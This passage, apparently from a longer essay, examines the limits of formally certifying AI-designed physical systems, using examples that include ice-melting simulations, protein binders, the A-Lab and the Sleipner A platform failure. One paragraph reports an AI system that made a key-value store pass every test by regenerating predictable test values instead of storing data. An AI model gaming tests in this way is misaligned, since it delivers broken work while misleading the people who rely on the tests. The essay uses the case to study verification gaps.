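One reply is that no empirical knowledge could meet this standard. Oreskes and colleagues accept that no general statement about nature can be certain. But if uncertainty alone is the objection, it applies equally to a speculative groundwater model and to the mechanics engineers use to put satellites in orbit, so it can't help anyone decide which to rely on.

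Three computer scientists, William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young, replied to Fetzer in a letter that Barwise quotes. Their example was an AND gate, a small circuit that should switch its output on only when both inputs are on. They conceded that a physical gate doesn't always behave like the mathematical function, but argued that the difference is small and that anyone who denies the two are related is denying that physical science is possible. This is a good answer to people who would reject certificates merely for being uncertain. But it depends on the difference being small, and engineers won't have decades of experience with a new kind of molecular machine, as they do with AND gates.

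Engineers usually need a model to be good enough for a particular job, and don't have to decide whether it is true. The philosopher Wendy Parker has developed this idea into an account of model evaluation that she calls the adequacy-for-purpose view. A DNA model that is typically off by one degree is adequate for showing that a strand with a margin of 3.7 degrees will stay paired, but not for ranking two strands whose melting temperatures differ by half a degree.

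Oreskes and colleagues were wary of earlier versions of the idea. Researchers working on a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, had suggested that a model need only be "adequate" for a "given purpose", in their case showing compliance with federal regulations. This leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. The hydrologist C. F. Tsang had suggested changing the performance criterion when the data are too uncertain for any model to meet it, and Oreskes and colleagues asked who would decide what was acceptable.

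Their worries are reasonable, but they concern the choice of purpose, which is part of the specification gap. They are a reason to fix the purpose before testing the model and not to change it afterwards. Adequacy is still a fact about the world, so no proof can establish it. But adequacy is a much weaker claim than truth, and experiments can support it far more easily.

### A world small enough to describe completely

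*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) applies Smith's argument to software that AI agents write. It describes an evaluator that accepts a program if the program meets a set of requirements under a model of the environment where it will run. The paper's *requirement gap* and *model gap* are the software versions of the specification gap and the model-reality gap.

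One of their examples shows both gaps. An AI system had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data and returns it on request. The new version ran about six times faster and passed every test, but it didn't save the data. The test values were predictable, so it regenerated them when asked. The requirements did not include keeping whatever users give the program, and the tests did not resemble real use, in which values can be anything.

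Krentsel and colleagues also describe an *evaluation gap*, which opens when the evaluator overlooks a violation that occurs within the model. A sound proof can close this gap. They consider two remedies for the model gap and find both insufficient. The first is to test the program directly in the world, but many conditions are too numerous, slow, expensive or risky to test, and some will arise only later. The second is to write a complete formal description of the world and prove the program correct against it, but that description would be another model, and adding detail would make it cover more while still leaving something out. Adding reviewers doesn't solve the problem either if they all work from the same requirements and model.

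They advise developers to keep narrowing the gaps with evidence from real use, by releasing a program to a few users first, watching whether its assumptions hold, and withdrawing it if they don't. That is sensible for software, but nobody can withdraw a microbe that has spread through a river.

Krentsel and colleagues limit their claim to open and changing systems, and concede that people can certify both gaps closed when they explicitly bound what they want and what the world contains. Their example is an 8-bit adder, a circuit that takes two whole numbers x and y from 0 to 255 and outputs

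(x + y) mod 256

which is the remainder after dividing the sum by 256. There are only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs. If people want nothing except the right output for every pair, and the circuit follows the fixed rules of Boolean logic, in which every signal is exactly 0 or 1, then the requirements and the model leave nothing out. The researchers stress that this holds for that one property. Timing, power consumption, tolerance of heat and behaviour when a part fails would each need a larger model, which could have gaps of its own.

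The certificate in this example depends mainly on the condition about Boolean logic. A silicon adder can overheat and output the wrong bits, so the certificate covers a chip only as long as the chip behaves like a Boolean circuit, which people have to check by measuring. Ladkin set the same limit when he assumed working hardware. Setting such a limit for a physical design would require knowing every law that affects it and everything it will come into contact with. Dalrymple and colleagues think that knowing the laws is already possible within certain domains. A strand in a sealed tube of salt water comes much closer to meeting both requirements than the same strand in a living cell.

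## How well physics, chemistry and biology can be computed

A strand of DNA in a sealed tube is a good candidate for a certificate only if someone can calculate what will happen in the tube. In August 2024, researchers and engineers began arguing online about how much of the physical world can be calculated. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) criticised two proposals for proving AI systems safe, including the plan by Dalrymple and colleagues. He wrote that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of symbolic rules on which to base a proof.

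Dickson added that perfect rules would not be enough, because a calculation also needs a starting state and enough computing power. One of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one stripped-down bacterial cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers who mapped a millionth of a human brain needed years and 1.4 petabytes of storage. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would fill more than a billion one-terabyte drives.

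In *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2024) reported "a lot of misunderstanding and skepticism" about physics and the engineering models built on it. Omohundro, who had written the other proposal with the physicist Max Tegmark, also replied directly to Dickson. Citing the physicist Sean Carroll, he said that the laws behind everyday phenomena are completely known. He added that engineers in each branch have their own formal models and know where they hold, and that nobody has to prove things about arbitrary systems, because designers can choose systems whose safety is easy to prove.

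Another participant offered to bet that the known laws would turn out to be incomplete even for everyday life. The same participant argued that nobody could tell whether they are complete, since no computer can work out what the fundamental laws imply for a turbulent stream or a factory process. Engineers use separate approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and get much of the information they need from measurements. Someone who knew only the fundamental theory and had never seen water freeze could not predict how it freezes under pressure.

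### What Carroll claims

Carroll (2021) argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* that the Core Theory is accurate and complete for everything people normally encounter, including all of chemistry and biology. The Core Theory combines the Standard Model, which covers the known particles and every force except gravity, with Einstein's account of gravity where gravity is weak.

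His argument depends on a feature of such theories that older physics lacked. Nothing in Newton's law of gravity indicated where it would fail. It might have failed for strong gravity, for weak gravity or at high speeds, and only experiments could show which. The Core Theory is an effective field theory, which means that it describes nature up to some energy per particle, the cutoff, and comes with an estimate of how much unknown physics above the cutoff could matter below it. The leading unknown effects shrink roughly in proportion to

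E / Λ

where E is the energy of the process and Λ the cutoff. Accelerators have tested the theory up to about 10¹¹ electron volts (eV) per particle, while chemical reactions involve a few eV. For chemistry the ratio is therefore less than one in a billion.

The other way the theory could fail is if an undiscovered particle or force affects ordinary matter. A rule called crossing symmetry implies that colliding electrons with their antiparticles could create any particle that interacts with electrons. Such collisions have ruled out unknown light particles that interact at least as strongly as neutrinos, which interact so weakly that only about one of the roughly 10²¹ that pass through a person in a lifetime hits anything. Heavier particles could exist, but they would be too short-lived or too rare to matter. A new force acting between neighbouring atoms would have to be less than a millionth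 as strong as electromagnetism.

This is a good answer to the critic's bet, though it assumes that quantum mechanics, relativity and locality (the principle that distant events don't affect each other directly) hold at these energies. Carroll says he is offering good reasons, not proof. The critic's own examples, cosmic rays and dark matter, don't weaken the answer, because most cosmic rays have energies well inside the tested range and dark matter has no noticeable effect on objects on Earth.

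Carroll also says that it would be "ludicrous" to claim that anyone understands the correct theory of higher levels, such as psychology or economics. In *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism*, the philosopher Emily Adlam (2024) distinguishes the claim that events at small scales fix everything at large scales from the claim that scientists can derive the large from the small. She thinks quantum field theory gives some reason to question the first claim. Even if it is true, the second can fail, because the derivation that a certificate needs may require extra assumptions too complicated for anyone to write down. Replying to Omohundro's request, the mathematician Jobst Heitzig objected, much as Smith had in 1985, that a proof is only about a model.

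### The melting point of ice

Participants in the 2024 discussion used the freezing of water as a test case. One who sided with Omohundro thought that an unlimited computer running the Standard Model without approximations would get the freezing point right, but he was not sure whether existing simulations did. Several research groups have since published figures that show the effect of replacing the exact laws with equations people can solve.

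For water, we can ignore almost everything in the Core Theory without noticeable error, except that electrons and atomic nuclei attract and repel each other electrically. The remaining equation is still too hard to solve directly. A water molecule has ten electrons with three coordinates each, so their wave function depends on 30 numbers. Storing it on a coarse grid, with ten points per coordinate, would take 10³⁰ values.

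Density functional theory (DFT) avoids this by working with the density of the electrons, which depends on only three coordinates and would need a thousand values on the same grid. A theorem guarantees that the density determines the lowest energy exactly, but nobody knows the exact formula, called a functional, so physicists use approximate ones. These only partly describe how electrons avoid one another, and the simpler ones also miss the weak van der Waals attraction between molecules.

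*Assessment of First-Principles Methods in Modeling the Melting Properties of Water* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares four functionals with two other methods, MB-pol and q-TIP4P/F. MB-pol is based on very accurate quantum calculations for small groups of molecules, while q-TIP4P/F is a simpler model with parameters fitted to measurements. *Understanding the Density Maximum of Water with Machine Learned Potentials* (2026) adds figures for PBE, one of the most widely used functionals, and two improvements on it. Real ice melts at 0 °C, so each temperature in the table is also the size of the error.

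| Method | Predicted melting point of ice |
|---|---|
| PBE | 112 °C |
| PBE with van der Waals attraction | 67 °C |
| PBE0 with van der Waals attraction | 41 °C |
| SCAN | 57 °C |
| SCAN0 | 49 °C |
| revPBE-D3 | 40 °C |
| revPBE0-D3 | 30 °C |
| MB-pol | −11 °C |
| q-TIP4P/F | −22 °C |

In PBE calculations, ice melts above 100 °C, the temperature at which real water boils. Such large errors in melting point correspond to small errors in energy. Ice melts at the temperature where ice and liquid water have equal free energy, and near that point the difference between them changes by only about 0.23 thousandths of an electron volt (meV) per molecule for each degree. SCAN's error of 57 degrees corresponds to about 13 meV per molecule, which is less than half a percent of the energy of a bond between two carbon atoms. Chemists traditionally call a calculation accurate if it is within 43 meV, and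 an error of that size could move the melting point by almost 190 degrees.

MB-pol comes closer to the measured value than any of the functionals, which fits Carroll's view that the underlying laws are right and the errors come from the approximations. But MB-pol models only water, and nobody can build a similar model for every substance a designer might propose.

Better physics doesn't always give a better prediction either. Many simulations treat atomic nuclei as classical points, although hydrogen nuclei are light enough for quantum mechanics to blur their positions. Ice made with tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that blurs less, melts 4.5 degrees higher than ordinary ice. Li and colleagues infer from this that the blurring lowers the melting point of ordinary ice by more than 4.5 degrees. When they included the blurring in their simulations, the melting points predicted by all four functionals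 rose instead, by 7 to 19 degrees. MB-pol's prediction fell by about 4 degrees, but it was already too low. All five predictions ended up further from the true value because some of the errors had previously cancelled, as in the groundwater example.

### Leaving out the electrons

DFT is still too slow for simulating many thousands of atoms over long periods. Simulations at that scale leave out the electrons and use a force field, a function that takes the positions of the atoms and returns the forces on them. Older force fields treat bonds roughly as springs. Machine-learned force fields, also called interatomic potentials, are neural networks or similar programs trained on DFT results, so they are surrogates for DFT.

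A good surrogate adds little error to that of the theory it reproduces. *Phase equilibrium of water with hexagonal and cubic ice* (2021) found that the SCAN functional, with classical nuclei, puts the melting point of ice 35 degrees too high, and that a neural network trained on SCAN differed from SCAN by only 4 degrees. But four surrogates that different groups had trained to reproduce another functional, revPBE0-D3, put the melting point at −27, 2, 17 and 23 °C, again with classical nuclei.

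Li and colleagues, who had trained the surrogate that gave 23 °C, investigated why it disagreed with the one that gave 2 °C. The two groups had used the same DFT program and settings, and a network of the other group's type behaved like Li and colleagues' own when trained on their data, so the likely cause was the training data. They then ran a short simulation directly with DFT. Their surrogate closely matched the arrangement of the molecules in that simulation, and the other surrogate matched it less well. The surrogate that came within 2 degrees of the real melting point was therefore the worse copy of DFT. Anyone who compared the two only with the measured melting point would have chosen it, but its agreement there was lucky and gave no reason to expect accurate results for other properties.

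Developers now offer "universal" force fields for almost any combination of elements. They usually test these models against more results from density functional theory (DFT), which shows how well the models copy DFT but does not reveal any error in DFT itself. *UniFFBench* (Mannan, Bihani and colleagues, 2025) instead tested six of them against laboratory measurements of about 1,500 minerals.

Two of the six, CHGNet and M3GNet, failed on more than 85% of the minerals, either because the simulated crystal broke down or because the predictions were off by more than 100%. Two others, Orb and MatterSim, completed every simulation. Even the best models had density errors above the 2 to 3% that Mannan and colleagues consider acceptable in practice. Two newer models trained on much more data, UMA and MACE-OMAT, were off by 5.3% and 6.9% on average.

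A model's accuracy on one property was also a poor indicator of its accuracy on another. Orb was among the best at density, but its predictions of elastic coefficients, which describe how strongly a crystal resists being squeezed or sheared, were typically wrong by more than 80%. Mannan and colleagues suspect this is because Orb predicts forces directly instead of deriving them from an energy. The most worrying result for a certificate is that the usual error measures, taken early in a simulation, were poor predictors of whether it would later break down, so a checker could not have used them to return *unknown*.

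Machine-learned force fields are improving quickly. The *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) describes them as having gone from "promising" to "practically useful", but lists reliable uncertainty estimates and stress-tested validation among the things still missing. A model can be very useful for choosing which materials to make next and still be too inaccurate to certify a material that nobody will test.

### Leaving out the atoms

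A bridge contains far too many atoms for any force field. Engineers treat steel as a smooth material with a few constants, such as Young's modulus, which measures how stiff it is. This leaves out the individual crystals in the metal, along with tiny cracks and voids unless someone adds them. For a beam fixed at one end, with a weight on the other, the sag is

d = F L³ / (3 E I)

where F is the weight, L the length, E Young's modulus and I a number that depends on the beam's cross-section. If the value of E in the model is 25% too high, the real beam will sag 25% further than calculated.

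A force field would be a poor source for E. Most of the stable models in the mineral tests had typical errors of 20 to 25% for the elastic coefficient they predicted best, and UMA's typical error for Young's modulus was 79%. Engineers instead measure E by pulling on a steel bar and recording how far it stretches. The resulting model uses almost no quantum mechanics, and for ordinary loads it is far more accurate than one calculated from the steel's atoms.

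Physicists also use higher-level theories with constants taken from a lower-level theory or from data. According to *On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective* (2019), calculations in the lower-level theory are usually much harder or nearly impossible, but once a few constants are known, the higher-level theory is an equally valid description of its own phenomena. Omohundro is therefore right that engineers have reliable formal models, but much of that reliability comes from measurement, as his critic says. This matters most for a new material, because a certificate has to use calculated constants until somebody stretches a bar of the material to measure them.

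Models of cells leave out even more detail. The 2022 simulation that Dickson mentioned tracked how many molecules of each kind the cell contained and roughly where they were, but not every atom. It used rates for the reactions between the molecules. Many such rates come from experiments on other organisms or in test tubes, where conditions differ, as they did for GATCCGGATC in crowded solutions.

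Another approach is to train a neural network on measurements from living cells. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven such models on predicting how the activity of a cell's genes changes when researchers turn one or two genes up or down. None beat deliberately simple baselines. For a pair of genes, one baseline added up the effects of changing each gene separately, so it could not predict any interaction between them. Researchers can say how many degrees a functional is off for ice, and often why, but they are still looking for models that reliably capture interactions between genes in cells.

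### Designing around what cannot be computed

Omohundro had a further reply to the problem of computing power, which is that a proof doesn't always require a simulation. A weight on an ideal spring keeps a constant total energy,

U = ½mv² + ½kx²

where m is the weight's mass, v its speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from the resting point. Since ½mv² is never negative, x can never exceed √(2U/k). With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and an energy of one joule, the weight stays within 10 centimetres of the resting point forever, and nobody has to calculate where it will be at any moment. Friction only removes energy, so the limit still holds for a spring with friction.

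This reply works well when the designer can choose parts that behave simply. A bridge engineer can pick a shape whose forces are easy to calculate, and Eric Drexler's method for designing molecular machines relies on a similar freedom. A drug designer, however, can't choose the proteins and cells that the drug will encounter. Even when the parts are simple, the limit on how far the weight travels depends on the actual spring, since a spring that weakens with age will let the weight travel further.

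Omohundro largely accepted this. He agreed that nobody can yet calculate the effects of an arbitrary DNA sequence on living things, but said he wanted proofs of much simpler facts, such as that a laboratory machine will run only jobs approved by a responsible authority. So he and Dickson disagree less than it first appears. Both would expect good models of bridges and circuits, and neither expects a proof any time soon that a new molecule is harmless in the body.

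Dickson's point about starting states also applies more to some designs than to others. The melting temperature of a DNA strand doesn't depend on where each molecule started, because the molecules soon settle into the same overall balance. A chemist needs to know what is in the tube, how much of it there is, and the temperature. This shortcut doesn't work for a brain or a river, where the outcome can depend on details that nobody has recorded.

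### Designed proteins in the laboratory

Experiments on finished designs test the whole chain at once. The largest body of evidence concerns binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target such as a receptor on a cell's surface. Many medicines and diagnostic tests depend on them. An AI system can propose thousands of binders, and researchers then use a computational filter to choose which to make.

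The usual filter is a program such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence. Researchers use it to predict the binder and target together, and keep designs for which it predicts the intended fit with high confidence. *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design* (Overath, Rygaard and colleagues, 2025) compiles data on 3,766 designed binders that laboratories had made and tested against 15 targets. Most had passed such a filter, but only 11.6% of the 3,766, about 440, bound their target.

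Newer methods do better. *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues, 2025) reported that laboratory instruments detected binding in 10 to 100% of designs, depending on the target, with an average of about 46%. Before testing, the designs had to pass a confidence filter based on AlphaFold2 and score well in Rosetta, a program that estimates how favourable the contact between two proteins is. "One-shot" means the designs needed no further rounds of improvement, but the researchers still tested them before anyone used them.

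Neither filter is a certificate. AlphaFold2's confidence score estimates how accurate its predicted structure is, but does not calculate how tightly two proteins bind. Calculating binding strength would involve the same difficulty as calculating the melting of ice. At room temperature, an error of 59 meV in the binding energy changes the predicted strength tenfold. The binding energy is also a small difference between large quantities, because both proteins have to push water aside before they can touch.

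Some designs also fail before the protein can bind its target. The cells meant to make the protein may produce too little of it, or the protein may fold into the wrong shape or clump. A filter that evaluates only the protein bound to its target gives little information about these problems. Some of the recorded failures may also be binders too weak for the instrument to detect.

### Whether the A-Lab's compounds were new

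The best-known test of predicted materials took place at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that mixes powders, heats them and analyses the products. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Each target's energy, calculated with DFT, had to be within about 10 meV per atom of the lowest energy of any combination of substances with the same ingredients, and calculations also had to predict that the target would survive in air. The laboratory counted a target as made if its software concluded from an X-ray pattern that the target formed more than half of the product.

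The researchers attributed 11 of the 17 failures to reactions that were too slow. The DFT energies may have been right in those cases. The filter tested whether a compound would be stable once it existed, not whether the ingredients would form it within hours in a furnace.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They argued that the automated analysis was unreliable and that many of the products were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less neatly than predicted. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, conceded that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can do.

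The disagreement about neatness comes from something the filter left out. In the predicted crystals, each element had its own set of positions. In real crystals two similar metals often share positions at random, and heat favours this disorder. For two metals in equal amounts, random mixing lowers the free energy at temperature T by up to

k_B T ln 2

per shared position, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 °C, a common furnace temperature for such compounds, that is 76 meV. In an oxide with two oxygen atoms for each metal atom, it comes to about 25 meV per atom, more than twice the 10 meV that the filter allowed. The energies behind the filter were for absolute zero, where this term vanishes. Machine-learned force fields have trouble with disorder too: in the mineral tests, errors were typically two to three times larger for minerals whose atoms share positions.

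The same question arose over MatterGen, a Microsoft system that generates crystals with requested properties. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) asked MatterGen for a material with a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 200 gigapascals. They made one of the proposed materials, TaCr₂O₆, and measured 169 gigapascals. In *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, Juelsholt (2025) replied that the product was a disordered compound that chemists had described in 1972 and that was in MatterGen's training data.

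Unlike a claim of discovery, a certificate for a battery or a turbine blade can cover a known material, but the material must have the predicted structure and properties. A known compound with disordered atoms can conduct electricity or resist corrosion differently from the ordered crystal in the calculation. A shortfall of 31 gigapascals would also violate any specification that required 190 gigapascals.

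### Comparing the success rates

The figures of 71% for the A-Lab and 11.6% for protein binders don't show that materials are easier to predict than proteins, because the A-Lab could try several recipes for each compound. Only 37% of the 355 recipes it tried produced their target. The protein figures depend just as much on how successes are counted. *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (Chai Discovery, 2025) reports that about 16% of the company's designed antibodies bound, but that half of its 52 targets had at least one binder among the 20 or fewer designs tried for each.

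The criteria for success also differ. A binder passes if it attaches to its target, even if it would be useless as a medicine. An A-Lab compound passed if it seemed to exist, whatever its properties. Researchers also choose their own targets and may prefer ones where they expect to succeed. Success rates can show whether one filter is better than another when the laboratory, targets and test are the same, but comparing rates across fields gives very little evidence about which science is easier to compute.

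These filters were also not meant to supply the confidence that a certificate needs. Five working proteins are enough for a laboratory that can test fifty in a week, and a stricter filter might discard good designs. The success rates give a rough estimate of how likely a design is to work once it has passed a particular filter, but only for designs and targets like those already tested. In one BindCraft study, the success rate ranged from 10% to 100% across targets, and only laboratory tests showed which targets had high rates.

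## Testing a model against experiment

Laboratory success rates show how well a filter picks designs, but not how far off a particular prediction may be. Engineers find that out by comparing predictions with measurements, one quantity at a time. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes standards for this that distinguish two ways a calculation can go wrong.

Verification should catch errors in how a computer solves the model's equations. Even when the computer solves them well, the equations can describe the object poorly, and finding that out takes validation.

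Engineers verify a program by giving it problems with known exact answers. They can also verify a particular calculation by repeating it in more detail. To calculate the forces in a concrete wall, for example, a program divides the wall into a mesh of small blocks and solves the equations approximately for each block. Suppose a force comes out as 96 units, then 104 when the engineer halves the size of the blocks, then 106 when she halves it again. The second change is a quarter of the first. If that pattern continues, further halving should bring the answer to about 106.7, so the numerical error in the last result is about 0.7.

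*The Reliability of Computer Predictions* (Babuška and Oden, 2006) argues that verification is possible with a high degree of confidence, and that validation is the main obstacle to reliable predictions. A certificate can make verification stricter still, because a proof can bound the numerical error.

### The loss of Sleipner A

On 23 August 1991, engineers were lowering the concrete base of a gas platform, Sleipner A, into a fjord near Stavanger, Norway, so that they could float the deck over it. A wall failed when the base was about five metres short of the planned depth. Water came in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank and broke up. In *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000) put the cost of the structure at $180 million and the total loss at about $700 million. The firm that designed the platform had hired Collins and Vecchio to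 help explain the failure.

The base was a cluster of 24 hollow cells. Where the cells met, they enclosed small triangular shafts called tricells, which were open at the top and filled with water as the base went down. The tricell walls had to hold that water back. Engineers measure the water's pressure as a "head", the depth of water that would produce it.

| Tricell wall of Sleipner A | Head of water |
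|---|---|
| Load the wall should have carried safely | 70 m |
| Strength needed for a safety factor of 1.5 | 105 m |
| Strength predicted by the formula in the design code | 120 m |
| Strength predicted by Collins and Vecchio's later analysis | 62 m |
| Actual failure | about 65 m |

The computer analysis had underestimated the shear at the ends of the wall, the force that tends to slide one slice of the wall past the next. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute that advised the owner's investigation, put the underestimate at 47% and traced it to an inaccurate mesh-based (finite element) calculation. This was a failure of verification, because the program had not solved its own equations accurately.

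A hand calculation would have revealed the error. Water presses evenly on the wall, and by symmetry each end carries half the load, so the shear at each end is

V = pL / 2

where p is the pressure and L the width of the wall. NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), an exercise from an association for engineering simulation, works through a simplified tricell with a wall five metres wide. At a head of 65 metres, the formula gives about 1,600 kilonewtons for each metre of the wall's height. A result 47% too low would have been about 850.

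NAFEMS also repeated the calculation with different meshes. When it calculated the shear from the stresses in the blocks on one side of the critical section, coarse meshes gave a force in the wrong direction. Even on the finest mesh, the results from the two sides of the section differed by about a fifth of the true value. But the same calculations also produced the forces at the corners of the blocks, and adding these up gave the exact shear. A checker that required the forces on every wall to balance could have rejected the design's shear figures without any information about concrete.

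No such check would have caught the other error that Collins and colleagues describe. The designers used a formula from the 1977 Norwegian concrete code that greatly overestimated how much compression along a wall adds to its shear resistance. That formula led to the predicted strength of 120 metres. If the prediction assumes the correct shear, the wall would have met the 105-metre requirement on paper even with a perfect calculation, so Sleipner was also a failure of validation. SINTEF's account doesn't mention the formula, but lists reinforcement poorly anchored in the concrete alongside the computing error.

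Both errors that Collins and colleagues identify made the wall seem safer than it was. The software checked several thousand places under several hundred combinations of loads and flagged the critical ones for engineers to examine by hand, but it didn't flag the ends of the tricell walls. The project's formal quality checks also missed the problem. The designers couldn't have made every wall much thicker as a precaution, because the base had to float.

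The later prediction of 62 metres is close to the actual failure, but Collins and Vecchio made it already knowing what had happened, using a theory from their own university. The builder, Norwegian Contractors, provided independent evidence by commissioning a full-scale trial of eight test sections. According to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018), the trial confirmed the causes engineers had identified. A similar trial before construction could have exposed the weak wall in time to add steel.

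### Separating the model's error from the others

A prediction can disagree with a measurement for reasons other than a faulty model. Suppose a steel bar two metres long, 40 millimetres wide and 20 millimetres thick sticks out from a clamp, with a weight of 100 newtons on its free end. With a typical stiffness for steel, the beam formula predicts a sag of 50 millimetres, but an engineer measures 54. The steel might be less stiff than she assumed, the bar might be slightly too thin, or she might have misread the ruler.

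ASME's V&V 20 standard, which *Verification and Validation* (2021) applies to simulations of turbulence, deals with this by writing out all the errors. A simulated value S differs from the truth because of errors in the model, in the inputs and in the numerical solution. A measured value D differs from it because of errors in the experiment:

S = truth + e_model + e_input + e_num

D = truth + e_data

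Subtracting one from the other removes the unknown truth:

E = S − D = e_model + e_input + e_num − e_data

Nobody knows the last three errors exactly, but engineers can estimate how large each is likely to be. If the errors are independent, their combined uncertainty is

u = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_data²)

and the model error lies roughly within E ± u. For the bar, the figures might be as follows.

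| Source of uncertainty | Size |
|---|---|
| Numerical solution, from refining the mesh | 0.3 mm |
| Inputs: stiffness known to 2%, thickness to 1% | 1.8 mm |
| Measurement of the sag | 0.5 mm |
| Combined, u | 1.9 mm |

The thickness matters so much because the sag depends on its cube, so a 1% error in thickness becomes a 3% error in sag. Here E is 50 − 54 = −4 millimetres, and the model error is between about −5.9 and −2.1 millimetres. The model therefore underestimates the sag, and errors in the steel's stiffness or the ruler probably can't explain all of it. One likely cause is the clamp, which the formula treats as perfectly rigid. If the clamp rotates by a tenth of a degree, the end of the bar drops another 3.5 millimetres.

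"Roughly" is needed because the interval E ± u can miss the model error by chance. If each uncertainty is a standard deviation and the errors follow a bell curve, the interval contains the model error about two times in three. Doubling u raises this to about 95%, and the interval for the bar becomes −7.8 to −0.2 millimetres. The formula for u holds only if the errors are independent, which they aren't if the engineer uses one faulty ruler to measure both the bar's thickness and its sag.

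A poor experiment makes it easier for a model to appear to agree with the data. If the engineer could measure the sag only to within 10 millimetres, u would be about 10.2, and the model error could be anywhere from −14 to +6 millimetres. She could truthfully report that prediction and measurement agree within the uncertainty, but the model might still be wrong by 14 millimetres. For a certificate, the important figure is the end of the interval on the dangerous side, whether or not the interval includes zero.

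V&V 20 also has a limited scope. According to slides from Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research organisation, it suits single numbers and systems that behave the same way every time. For products that vary from one copy to the next, another standard, V&V 10, lets engineers compare the whole spread of predicted values with the spread of measured ones. A factory that makes ten thousand brackets needs this comparison because a model can correctly predict the strength of the average bracket and still be wrong about the weakest.

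### The validated range

The comparison above applies to one bar, one weight and one clamp. To rely on the formula more widely, the engineer has to repeat the comparison with other bars and weights. A model's validated range is the set of conditions under which people have compared it with experiment and found it accurate enough for the stated use. According to ASME's *VVUQ Intro Module Part 3 Validation* (2025), a model's ability to predict depends partly on whether it has been tested at enough points and partly on how the conditions of its intended use relate to those tests.

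A new design often lies outside the validated range because it is new. People ask for a new turbine alloy because they want to run the turbine hotter than existing alloys allow, so the most important measurements, those at the higher temperatures, are often missing. Testing also has practical limits, since a laboratory can stretch a steel sample for months but not for the century a bridge has to last.

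A design with more features is also more likely to fall outside the range that people have tested. Suppose a design has 20 relevant features, each with an independent 95% chance of being within that range. The chance that all 20 are within range is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Even if they all are, nobody may have tested that combination. For example, an engineer who has tested short bars with heavy weights and long bars with light weights has covered every length and every weight, but has never put a heavy weight on a long bar.

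A range can also have a limit that nobody has written down. GATCCGGATC in PEG would have seemed within range if judged only by temperature, salt and strand concentration.

*Validation in Fusion Research* (2008), a set of guidelines for physicists who simulate hot plasmas, uses the term *qualification* for a theoretical account of where a model should apply. For example, the DLVO theory of colloids should work for gaps much wider than a water molecule. A model's theoretical range can extend well beyond the conditions in which it has been tested. Carroll's case for the known laws of physics is an unusually strong example of qualification, because the theory itself provides an estimate of where it fails. Most engineering formulas lack such an estimate, so their users have to judge which omitted effects might become important.

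The fusion guidelines also recommend ranking measurable quantities by how many effects combine to produce them. The sag of the bar depends on both how much the steel bends and how much the clamp turns, so an overestimate of one could hide an underestimate of the other, as happened with the groundwater models. The angle of the bar where it leaves the clamp depends almost entirely on the clamp, so measuring both the angle and the sag makes it harder for errors to cancel unnoticed.

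The replacement for Sleipner A shows the advantage of using design methods that have worked before. The gas field could have been earning perhaps a million dollars a day, so the engineers did not wait for the software to be corrected. They designed the new base by hand, using the slide-rule-era methods that had produced the first platforms of this type 20 years earlier, and successfully joined it to its deck in April 1993. An AI system asked for an entirely new kind of structure would have no such record to rely on.

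### Parameters and discrepancy

Many models contain numbers that nobody can measure directly, and engineers choose them by fitting the model to data. This makes it harder to find the model's error, because a well-chosen parameter can hide a wrong equation. In 2001 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed estimating the parameters and the error together:

observation = model(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

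Here x stands for the conditions an experimenter can set, such as temperature or load, and θ for the unknown parameters. The function δ(x) is the model discrepancy, the error that remains when the parameters have their best values. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, write that it is reasonable to expect some discrepancy in most problems, because computer models usually rest on simplifying assumptions that aren't true.

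Kennedy and O'Hagan used a Gaussian process to represent δ(x) instead of assuming a formula for it. A Gaussian process assigns a probability to every possible curve and gives higher probabilities to smooth ones. Measurements then rule out the curves that don't fit. In the usual version, the average curve before any measurements is zero, so the method initially gives equal probability to the model's predictions being too high or too low.

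The difficulty is that data alone can't separate θ from δ. Choose any value of θ, even an absurd one, and define

δ(x) = truth(x) − model(x, θ)

For any value of θ, there is a discrepancy curve that, added to the model, gives the truth exactly. Perfect measurements at every value of x would fit all these combinations of θ and curve equally well. If the method rates one combination as more probable, that is because of the assumptions about which curves are likely.

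*Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (Li and Xiong, 2026) found in an artificial test that more measurements didn't help the Kennedy–O'Hagan method find the right parameter. The true value was 2.5, and the permitted range was 1.5 to 3.5. Over 50 repetitions, the method's typical error was about 0.49 with 11 measurements and 0.54 with 61. Picking a number at random from that range would have given an error of about 0.58.

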